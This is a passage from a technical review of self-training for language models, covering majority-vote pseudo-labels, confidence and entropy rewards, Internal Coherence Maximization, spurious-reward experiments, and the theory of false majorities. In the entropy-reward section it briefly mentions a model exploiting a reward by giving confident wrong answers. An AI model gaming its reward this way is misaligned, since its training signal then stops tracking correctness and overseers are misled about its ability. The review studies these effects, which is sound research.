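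Before training in the difficulty experiment, the model got only 25.9% of the easiest problems right, compared with 36.3% at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model got 71.2% right. Its low starting score was therefore probably due more to trouble finishing answers than to trouble with the mathematics.

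### How the model can beat the vote that trains it

With TTRL, a model's single attempts can score well above the starting model's majority vote. On AMC, single attempts by the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points above the starting model's vote among 16 attempts. If a model only learned its pseudo-labels perfectly, it would always give the majority answer, and a single attempt would score exactly what the vote scored. Zuo and colleagues describe that score as the limit of older self-training methods such as that of Huang and colleagues.

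Even the older method sometimes exceeded the ceiling set by the starting vote. After Huang and colleagues trained their model, its single attempts scored 93.0% on the science test OpenBookQA, compared with 90.0% for the starting vote. Single attempts also beat the starting vote on two of the other five benchmarks. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from a correctly labelled question can help it on one with a wrong label. The ceiling argument doesn't account for this because it treats each question as separate.

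Repeating the vote during training allows the pseudo-labels to improve as the model does. Suppose 12 gets slightly more votes than the correct answer, 15, on some question. If training on other questions improves the model's algebra, 15 may overtake 12 and become the pseudo-label. In the AMC run, the accuracy of the vote rose along with the accuracy of single attempts. But errors learned on one question can also tip the vote on another toward a wrong answer.

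Zuo and colleagues offer a second explanation, the "lucky hit". When a pseudo-label is wrong, any rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly receives a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were initially right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those a gold label would have given, because the wrong answers varied so much.

Labels that matched no answer would do nearly as well when measured by the share of rollouts that get the right reward. If a model is right 13% of the time, giving every rollout a reward of 0 agrees with the gold label on 87% of them, but the model learns nothing. The average also doesn't show which rollouts get the wrong reward. Suppose 10 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 all have different wrong answers. The vote gives the right reward to 50 of the 64, or 78%. But the only positive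 advantages, +2.32 each, go to the rollouts with the shared wrong answer, while the correct ones get −0.43. Scattered mistakes make a false majority less likely, but when one occurs, training still reinforces the wrong answer.

Zuo and colleagues provide stronger evidence by also training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the gold labels of the MATH-500 test questions. Accuracy with majority-vote labels stayed close to accuracy with gold labels throughout training, so the majority-vote labels were nearly as useful as the gold labels for this model and benchmark.

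### Rewards for confidence

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. A reward for confidence doesn't, because it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It runs GRPO with a reward called self-certainty. For a rollout o in answer to a question q,

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

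Here |o| is the number of tokens in the rollout, |V| is the vocabulary size, and p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. The value is zero when every token is equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split gives 0, a 90–10 split gives 0.51 and a 99–1 split gives 1.61. The formula does not measure whether the answer is right. The hope is that models tend to be less confident when they lack the knowledge to answer.

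Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.0% for majority voting and 82.6% for gold labels. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on gold mathematics labels lowered it slightly to 8.5%. They credit this difference to Intuitor rewarding the whole rollout instead of just its ending.

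The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues say the model originally produced repetitive text, and becoming more confident would not teach it school arithmetic from scratch. Most of its gain must have come from learning to write a proper answer.

Entropy minimisation is a close relative. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one option has all the probability. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes for fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers to the questions, and training maximises

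$$J = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{H(p_1) + H(p_2) + \dots + H(p_T)}{T}\right]$$

Here T is the number of tokens in an answer, p₁ to p_T are the model's probability distributions for those tokens in order, and E is the average over questions and sampled answers. Training makes the model more certain of each next token in its own output. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful improvements in as few as 10 training steps, but also that reducing entropy further may eventually harm reasoning. The fast improvement is consistent with training bringing out habits the model already had, since 10 steps leave little time to learn new mathematics.

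*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups whole answers by meaning and measures entropy across the groups. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, with five ending in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, this entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all eight agreed, whether on the correct answer, 15, or on 12. The paper acknowledges that a model could exploit the reward with confident wrong answers, and it filters out questions with very high or very low entropy. The low-entropy filter removes questions with unanimous answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

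### Internal Coherence Maximization

Votes and confidence rewards treat each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their labels are verdicts on claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". For a dataset D of claims x and true-or-false labels y, the method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), tries to maximise

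$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is large when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) is a penalty that counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without this penalty, the search could label everything "true", making the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

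Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label the model considers most likely, with the other labelled claims in its prompt.
3. Repair any contradiction by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
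5. Repeat, sometimes revisiting claims that already have labels, so that early mistakes can be undone.

Developers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. With Llama 3.1 models, this gave 77.0% accuracy at judging GSM8K solutions, compared with 78.1% for gold labels. On TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, which involves choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues also tested a task people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts had a male author. Human judges got about 60% right, and ICM about 80%.

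In one task designed to make ICM fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but nothing in the instructions revealed this preference. ICM did no better than chance. The method can find distinctions that are already salient to the model, but it can't discover a particular person's arbitrary preferences.

In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses using ICM. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes. A separate reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about the same overall as one trained on high-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues had reported a stronger result, in which an assistant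 based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

The two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models were less evenly matched than the assistants. On a standard test of reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two of the hardest parts, it scored 66% while most of the others scored close to chance.

A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues makes the smaller results look less remarkable. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many gold labels. Feeding the model's predictions back in as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83–100%. So matching gold labels on these tasks isn't very hard with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, gold labels gained roughly 10 more points, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing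 and some collapsed to 50–55%.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On TruthfulQA, they found that the rule for deciding which labels were consistent with each other relied on the gold labels, so the 90.9% isn't a purely unsupervised result.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used harder data to test several methods that read the model's internal activations, along with a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM that reuses the model's predictions as examples. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning, even though the prompt was about truth. When the data mixed mathematics with questions of political values, the stand-in classified every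 liberal answer as correct. Labels can evidently be coherent and still track the wrong property, and this might go unnoticed in real use, where there are no gold labels to compare against.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The most serious objection to all of these results came from an experiment with deliberately bad rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and five kinds of reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, the gains were:

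- 29.1 points with gold labels
- 27.1 points with majority votes, taken once from the starting model
- 24.1 points with wrong labels
- 21.4 points with random rewards, decided by a coin toss for each rollout
- 13.8 points for putting any answer at all in the required box

Shao and colleagues labeled questions by majority vote, kept only those on which the vote was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that matched the wrong answer. The model's test score still rose by almost as much as it did with the full set of votes.

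Other model families responded very differently. The table also includes the models' use of Python, which mattered. Some models write a program as part of their reasoning and then make up its output because they can't run it.

| Model | Effect of spurious rewards on MATH-500 | Answers containing Python before training | MATH-500 when told to open with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Large gains | 65.0% | 49.4 → 64.4 |
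| Qwen2.5-7B | Clear gains, except with random rewards | 92.2% | 41.6 → 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | Roughly flat | None | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | Flat or worse | 98.0% | 21.4 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Little gain or worse | None | 36.8 → 15.2 |

### Why bad rewards can raise scores

One explanation for the reported gains is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, and found that most reported a score for the starting model well below its official or standardised results. They suggest causes such as poor prompts, short length limits and programs that failed to extract the answer. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under proper testing. Such training may mostly teach a model to cope with a poorly set up test.

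Shao and colleagues' results support part of this. Telling Qwen2.5-Math-7B to open with Python added 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. But bad formatting can't fully explain the gains from spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0%, so it had plenty of room to gain from better formatting, yet spurious rewards barely improved its score.

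Shao and colleagues' own explanation is that spurious rewards made the model write code more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote Python and 28.0% when it didn't. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with Python to 90% or more, and about 58% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. To test whether code was the cause, they rewarded only the word "python", which also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The format reward no longer helped when they combined it with a ban on Python. The wrong-label reward kept its full gain on MATH-500 under the same ban, however, so something else must have improved too, and they suggest that the model repeated itself less. Many of the wrong labels may also have been close enough to the truth that matching them took mostly sound reasoning.

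None of this explains how rewards assigned by coin toss can favour code, since the advantages average out to zero. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set margin. With a margin of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks an increase, only a large decrease. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits its upper limit at 0.024, so clipping can also block increases. Over many random updates, behaviour that is already common should therefore become more common. When the researchers switched clipping off, they no longer saw a consistent gain over 650 steps, although individual runs drifted up or down by chance.

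This account is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output. It also points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompts, which differed between experiments in this debate. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one rival study found the clipping bias too small to carry a signal and reported gains outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the outcome of training versions of OLMo-2 on random rewards depended on the starting model and the prompt. Even when a string of random tokens replaced the question, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

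The remaining possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this happened with the Qwen2.5 models. The paper found, according to *Checking the Checkers*, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

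Memorised answers don't explain all the results. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored answers. When they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised a way of approaching familiar problems as well as some of the answers. The AIME results are consistent with either kind of memorisation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and gold labels by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, gold labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

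Majority voting should therefore be compared with random rewards. On MATH-500, voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 5.7 points more than random rewards did, and each score on a 500-question test has a sampling error of about two points. Most of that model's improvement didn't depend on the information in the votes. Gains in Llama models are better evidence that the votes themselves help, because random rewards don't seem to improve those models.

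The two teams disagree about those models. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on their ten models for 100 steps and found consistent gains in the Qwen family but, with few exceptions, none elsewhere. Zuo and colleagues cite this work in their revision and report results for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, including the 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model both teams tested. Training settings may explain the difference. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a routine control, which the TTRL experiments don't include.

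## What theory says about learning from a wrong majority

In their 2026 analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues separated two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The policy may favour a wrong answer, or it may favour the right one but an unlucky set of rollouts may produce a different majority. Sampling more rollouts fixes the second problem but makes the first worse.

### Two sources of error

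Take a question with two possible answers, and let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is right. The trainer samples an odd number m of independent rollouts, so there are no ties. Three quantities describe the vote:

- B is 1 if the question has a false majority (ρ < 1/2) and 0 if it doesn't.
- V is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the answer the policy favours. This is the sampling variation.
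- U is the probability that the vote is wrong.

If the policy favours the right answer, the vote is wrong only when the sample departs from the policy's preference, so U = V. If the policy favours the wrong answer, the vote is wrong unless the sample departs from that preference, so U = 1 − V. One exact equation covers both cases:

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

For the sample to mislead, the share of correct rollouts has to land on the other side of one half from ρ, or exactly on it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, then gives

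$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big)$$

With m = 15 rollouts and ρ = 0.6, V is about 0.21, while the bound is 0.74, which is very loose. The bound matters because it falls exponentially as m grows, whether ρ is above or below one half.

| Rollouts | Vote is right if ρ = 0.6 | Vote is right if ρ = 0.4 | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.98 |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 0.74 |
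| 51 | 93% | 7% | 0.36 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 0.13 |

If 70% of the questions in a dataset have ρ = 0.6 and the other 30% have ρ = 0.4, a single attempt is right 54% of the time. Label accuracy is about 61% with 15 rollouts and 69% with 101, and it can never pass 70%. Average accuracy rises with more rollouts, but the labels get steadily worse on the 30% of questions with ρ = 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if α is the share of questions with a false majority, and every ρ is at least γ away from one half, the average of U is within exp(−2mγ²) of α.

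They use this to bound the trained model's true error, which is at most its error against the pseudo-labels, plus α, plus exp(−2mγ²), plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. More rollouts or more questions of the same kind will not reduce α. The bound is an upper limit on the damage false majorities could do, so a model may well do better. The proof covers only one update at a time, with the policy that produced the rollouts held fixed, and it applies to training on pairs of better and worse responses, not to GRPO.

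With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common. On questions with a false majority, the equation for U then becomes an inequality, with U between 1 − V and 1, because a sample that differs from the most common answer may also be wrong. Sampling has much the same effect as it does with two answers. If a policy gives a wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 25%, a small group of rollouts will quite often put the right answer ahead by luck, but a very large group almost never will.

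Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts while training a small Qwen mathematics model on AMC. Larger groups gave steadier labels and accuracy, as the theory predicts for sampling variation. The size of α depends on the questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of false majorities on several benchmarks and found that it rises sharply with difficulty. Self-generated labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where a model has the most to learn.

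### Why the outputs cannot reveal a false majority

Suppose that a policy answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time. If the correct answer is yes, ρ is 0.6, and if it is no, ρ is 0.4. The policy produces the same reasoning with the same probabilities in both cases, so any score computed from its outputs is also the same. A rule that uses only those outputs therefore cannot determine whether the majority answer is correct. More rollouts would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but they would not help determine which case holds.

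Agreement can still be a decent predictor of correctness on average, but measuring how good it is requires checking some gold labels. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with the correctness of the majority answer in twelve settings. The correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6. GPT-4.1's agreement averaged 0.89 on the science questions in GPQA, but its correlation with correctness was only 0.20.

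Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, as none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests.

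Other signals do somewhat better than the vote. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability, and tested how well different scores separated right from wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, self-consistency scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the model's final token probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732.

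The reasoning also gives some information about whether an answer is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut rollouts off partway and had the model finish them again. Correct rollouts returned to their original answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with scores between 0.54 and 0.80 on the same scale. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the intermediate steps in correct responses tend to favour the final answer early and keep favouring it.

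None of this contradicts the argument from the two cases, because the researchers found these patterns by comparing outputs with gold labels. Anyone who uses the patterns later relies on that outside knowledge, which can fail when conditions change. In Althoubi's experiment, the log-probability of the same model's answer predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. Someone who calibrated the signal in one mode and used it in the other would have trusted the wrong answers.

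### How training sharpens the leading answer

A false majority is a fact about one moment in training. To find out where repeated updates lead, He and colleagues started from the usual objective, in which the policy π earns a reward r and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

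Here y is a response to one question, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, so the two terms combine into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

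With a majority-vote reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone and rescales. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the step, its probability afterwards is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Equivalently, a full step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Whether the answer is right doesn't enter the formula.

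Suppose β = 1 and the policy answers 12 (wrong) with probability 40%, 15 (correct) with probability 30%, and something else with probability 30%. Each updated policy becomes the reference for the next step.

| Full steps | 12 (wrong) | 15 (correct) | At least one of eight attempts is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 51% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 25% |

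Had 12 been the correct answer, the same arithmetic would have taken the model from 40% to 93% accuracy.

In their sharpening theorem, He et al. assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, with the remaining probability shrinking geometrically by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. In the limit, responses that reach the majority answer keep their relative proportions, and the probability of every other response falls to zero.

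Training on single problems gives similar results. He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with a majority vote. The model's deterministic answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's existing preference.

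### Testing the theorem's assumptions

A probability that rises at every step need not converge to 1. It could go from 40% to 45%, then 47.5%, then 48.75%, and never reach 50%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the optimum. That is enough for convergence, but the stated rate holds only if η = 1, meaning every update reaches the optimum. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.94 per step instead of 0.37, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 35 steps instead of between two and three.

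Even full steps reach the stated rate only near the end. In the worked example, the probability outside the majority answer falls from 60% to 36%, 17% and then 7%, by factors of about 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. These factors approach 0.37 as the remaining probability shrinks. Under the appendix's condition, there is good reason to expect training to move the model toward the majority answer, but the theory doesn't predict how fast this happens in practice, because a real update covers an unknown fraction of a full step.

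The derivation also resets the reference policy after every step. If the penalty is always measured from the original model, the majority answer's optimal probability for β = 1 stays at 64% however long training lasts. This protection may be tiny in practice. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) normally used a coefficient of 0.001, for which the optimum multiplies the majority answer's starting odds by e^1000. That answer would end up with practically all of the probability even with a fixed reference.

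He and colleagues tested the assumption that the majority answer stays fixed on four problems, again training on each one separately. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to about 99% by the fiftieth. But they used 1,024 rollouts per step to reduce sampling noise, instead of their usual eight. An answer with a probability of 7% is missing from more than half of all groups of eight, so it can't win the vote in those groups, and training rewards some other answer. In Wang and colleagues' terms, V was almost zero in this test but would have started large in an ordinary run on the same problems. The theorem therefore fits a decisive majority much better than a narrow lead among scattered answers, where chance in the early votes may help determine which answer becomes dominant.

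The most serious gap between the theorem and real training is that the theorem treats each question separately, but in practice learning on one question can change the majority answer on another. This interaction can help. He et al. found that training on a single problem with mostly wrong pseudo-labels could still correct the model's answers to two other problems. Errors may also partly cancel when a batch contains many questions.

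Shared parameters can also produce an outcome that the theorem rules out. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward for agreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. This can't happen in the question-by-question analysis, because an answer that starts out rare on a question never becomes its majority answer. In a real model, however, an update that makes "0" more likely on every question could change the majority answer on many of them.

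The penalty does little to prevent the model from collapsing to the same answer for every question. Moving all of a question's probability to an answer that began with probability q incurs a penalty of at least β log(1/q). With β = 0.001, this is about 0.001 for an answer that began at 40% and about 0.014 for one that began at one in a million. The objective is higher when the model settles on each question's own majority answer, but only by about 0.013 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That difference may not matter if a constant answer is easier to learn, and some long runs have collapsed in this way.

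### When a model can check better than it can answer

Sharpening explains how self-training strengthens a preference, but not why the preference should be any good. One possible reason is that recognising a correct solution is often easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity they could measure. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f. A checker g scores each response, and a weight w turns the score into a decision about how much of that response to keep. The filtered distribution is

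$$f_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

and the generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained by filtering:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, the model acts as its own checker, so g = f.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its checks accept 80% of its correct responses and 30% of its wrong ones. Of all its responses, 32% are correct and accepted, and 18% are wrong and accepted. Filtering raises accuracy to 32/50 = 64%, which is a gap of 24 points. If the checks accepted both kinds equally often, the gap would be zero. If they accepted 30% of the correct responses and 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy would fall to 20%. In general, with u equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the gap on a single question is

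$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The checks can be poor and still help, provided that they favour correct responses at all.

A majority vote is also a checker, though a crude one. It accepts every response with the winning answer and rejects the rest. In the earlier dataset, where 70% of questions have ρ = 0.6 and 30% have ρ = 0.4, a very large vote raises filtered accuracy from 60% to 100% on the first group and lowers it from 40% to zero on the second, so the average gap is +16 points. A question with a false majority has a negative gap, and the average can be positive even when there are many such questions.

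Song and colleagues identify three conditions for improvement. The model's responses must vary in quality, the checks must carry information about correctness, and the updated model must closely reproduce the filtered distribution. If the updated model's accuracy is within ε of the filtered accuracy, its gain is within ε of the gap between the filtered accuracy and the original model's accuracy. A perfect training algorithm therefore gains exactly this gap in one round, and nothing if the gap is zero.

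Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 responses per question. The models labelled their own responses as correct or incorrect, scored them with written reasons, or compared them in pairs. The smallest models mostly gained nothing on mathematics. For larger models, the gap divided by the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining computation under some of these checking methods.

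On factual trivia questions, by contrast, Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters all had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a similar result from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, model judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

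Sudoku shows that a check that is easy in principle may be hard for a particular model. Checking a completed grid takes far less work than solving one, yet only the largest models improved on four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller versions had gaps close to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data for most models included many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku.

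When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with four Qwen1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the models could not recognise rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more than the gap predicts because they also learned the required answer format. Song and colleagues do not count this as self-improvement, but a simple comparison of scores before and after training would have included it.

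### The most likely response as a ceiling

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why self-training should help when it can't create information that isn't already in the model. They suggest that the model has "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard.

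Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.06. B has one continuation with probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. Token-by-token choice starts with A and therefore misses it. Once training has raised that response's probability above one half, token-by-token choice is certain to find it.

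Their theory uses the log-probability of the whole response under the original model as the self-reward. Training succeeds if the new model puts nearly all of its probability on the original model's most likely response, written y*(x), for nearly all questions x. The difficulty depends on coverage:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response has a probability of 1%, it appears about once in 100 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling responses and observing their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least roughly in proportion to C_cov. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can need fewer samples if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

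Complete responses to hard problems are long, so each one may be extremely improbable. Majority voting partly avoids this difficulty because it adds up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer. An answer can have a probability of 40% even though no single response comes close to that.

These guarantees show when training will reach the response with the highest self-reward. The benefit depends on whether that response is correct, which the guarantees don't address. Huang and colleagues found that it was often more accurate than a response chosen token by token. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 responses raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% in relative terms, but by only 2% on GSM8K. They reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which makes the results look somewhat better. In some experiments without training, choosing from more samples lowered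 accuracy. They blame weak starting models, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and the tendency of total probability to favour short responses that skip the reasoning.

With a majority vote as the self-reward, perfect sharpening would give an accuracy of 1 − α, the ceiling set by the starting vote. Wang and colleagues compared two trained models with this ceiling on MATH-500. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had solved, and a Qwen mathematics model solved nearly all of those that its own initial vote had solved. Both models also solved some problems that their initial votes had gotten wrong.

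## Label-corruption tests and gradient measurements

Training on correctly labelled questions can protect a model against wrong labels on others. Researchers have tested how much protection this gives by replacing gold labels with wrong ones. More recently, they have measured how far wrong labels shift the direction of a training update from the one gold labels would give.

### Replacing gold labels with the model's own mistakes

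In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles they call graph tasks. They corrupted up to 100% of the training labels for the Qwen models on mathematics and science, and up to 90% for the Llama models and for the graph tasks. They kept only questions that the starting model answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. To corrupt a label, they sampled 96 answers from the starting model and replaced the label with the most frequent wrong answer for the whole training run.

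When the majority answer to a question is wrong, an initial vote would probably have given this label. But Rahman and colleagues picked the questions at random, so they also corrupted many labels that a vote would have got right. In that respect the test is harsher than majority voting.

With up to 30% of labels corrupted, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean labels. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. The Llama models got worse on those two subjects from 50% onwards, as did the Qwen models on the graph tasks. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so part of their gains at 70% corruption may not have depended on the labels.

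Llama earned nearly the same training reward on mathematics at every level of corruption, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. It also fit clean labels quickly. With eight training questions in mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 updates, compared with 170 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. As rated by a judge model, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers while Qwen was learning methods.

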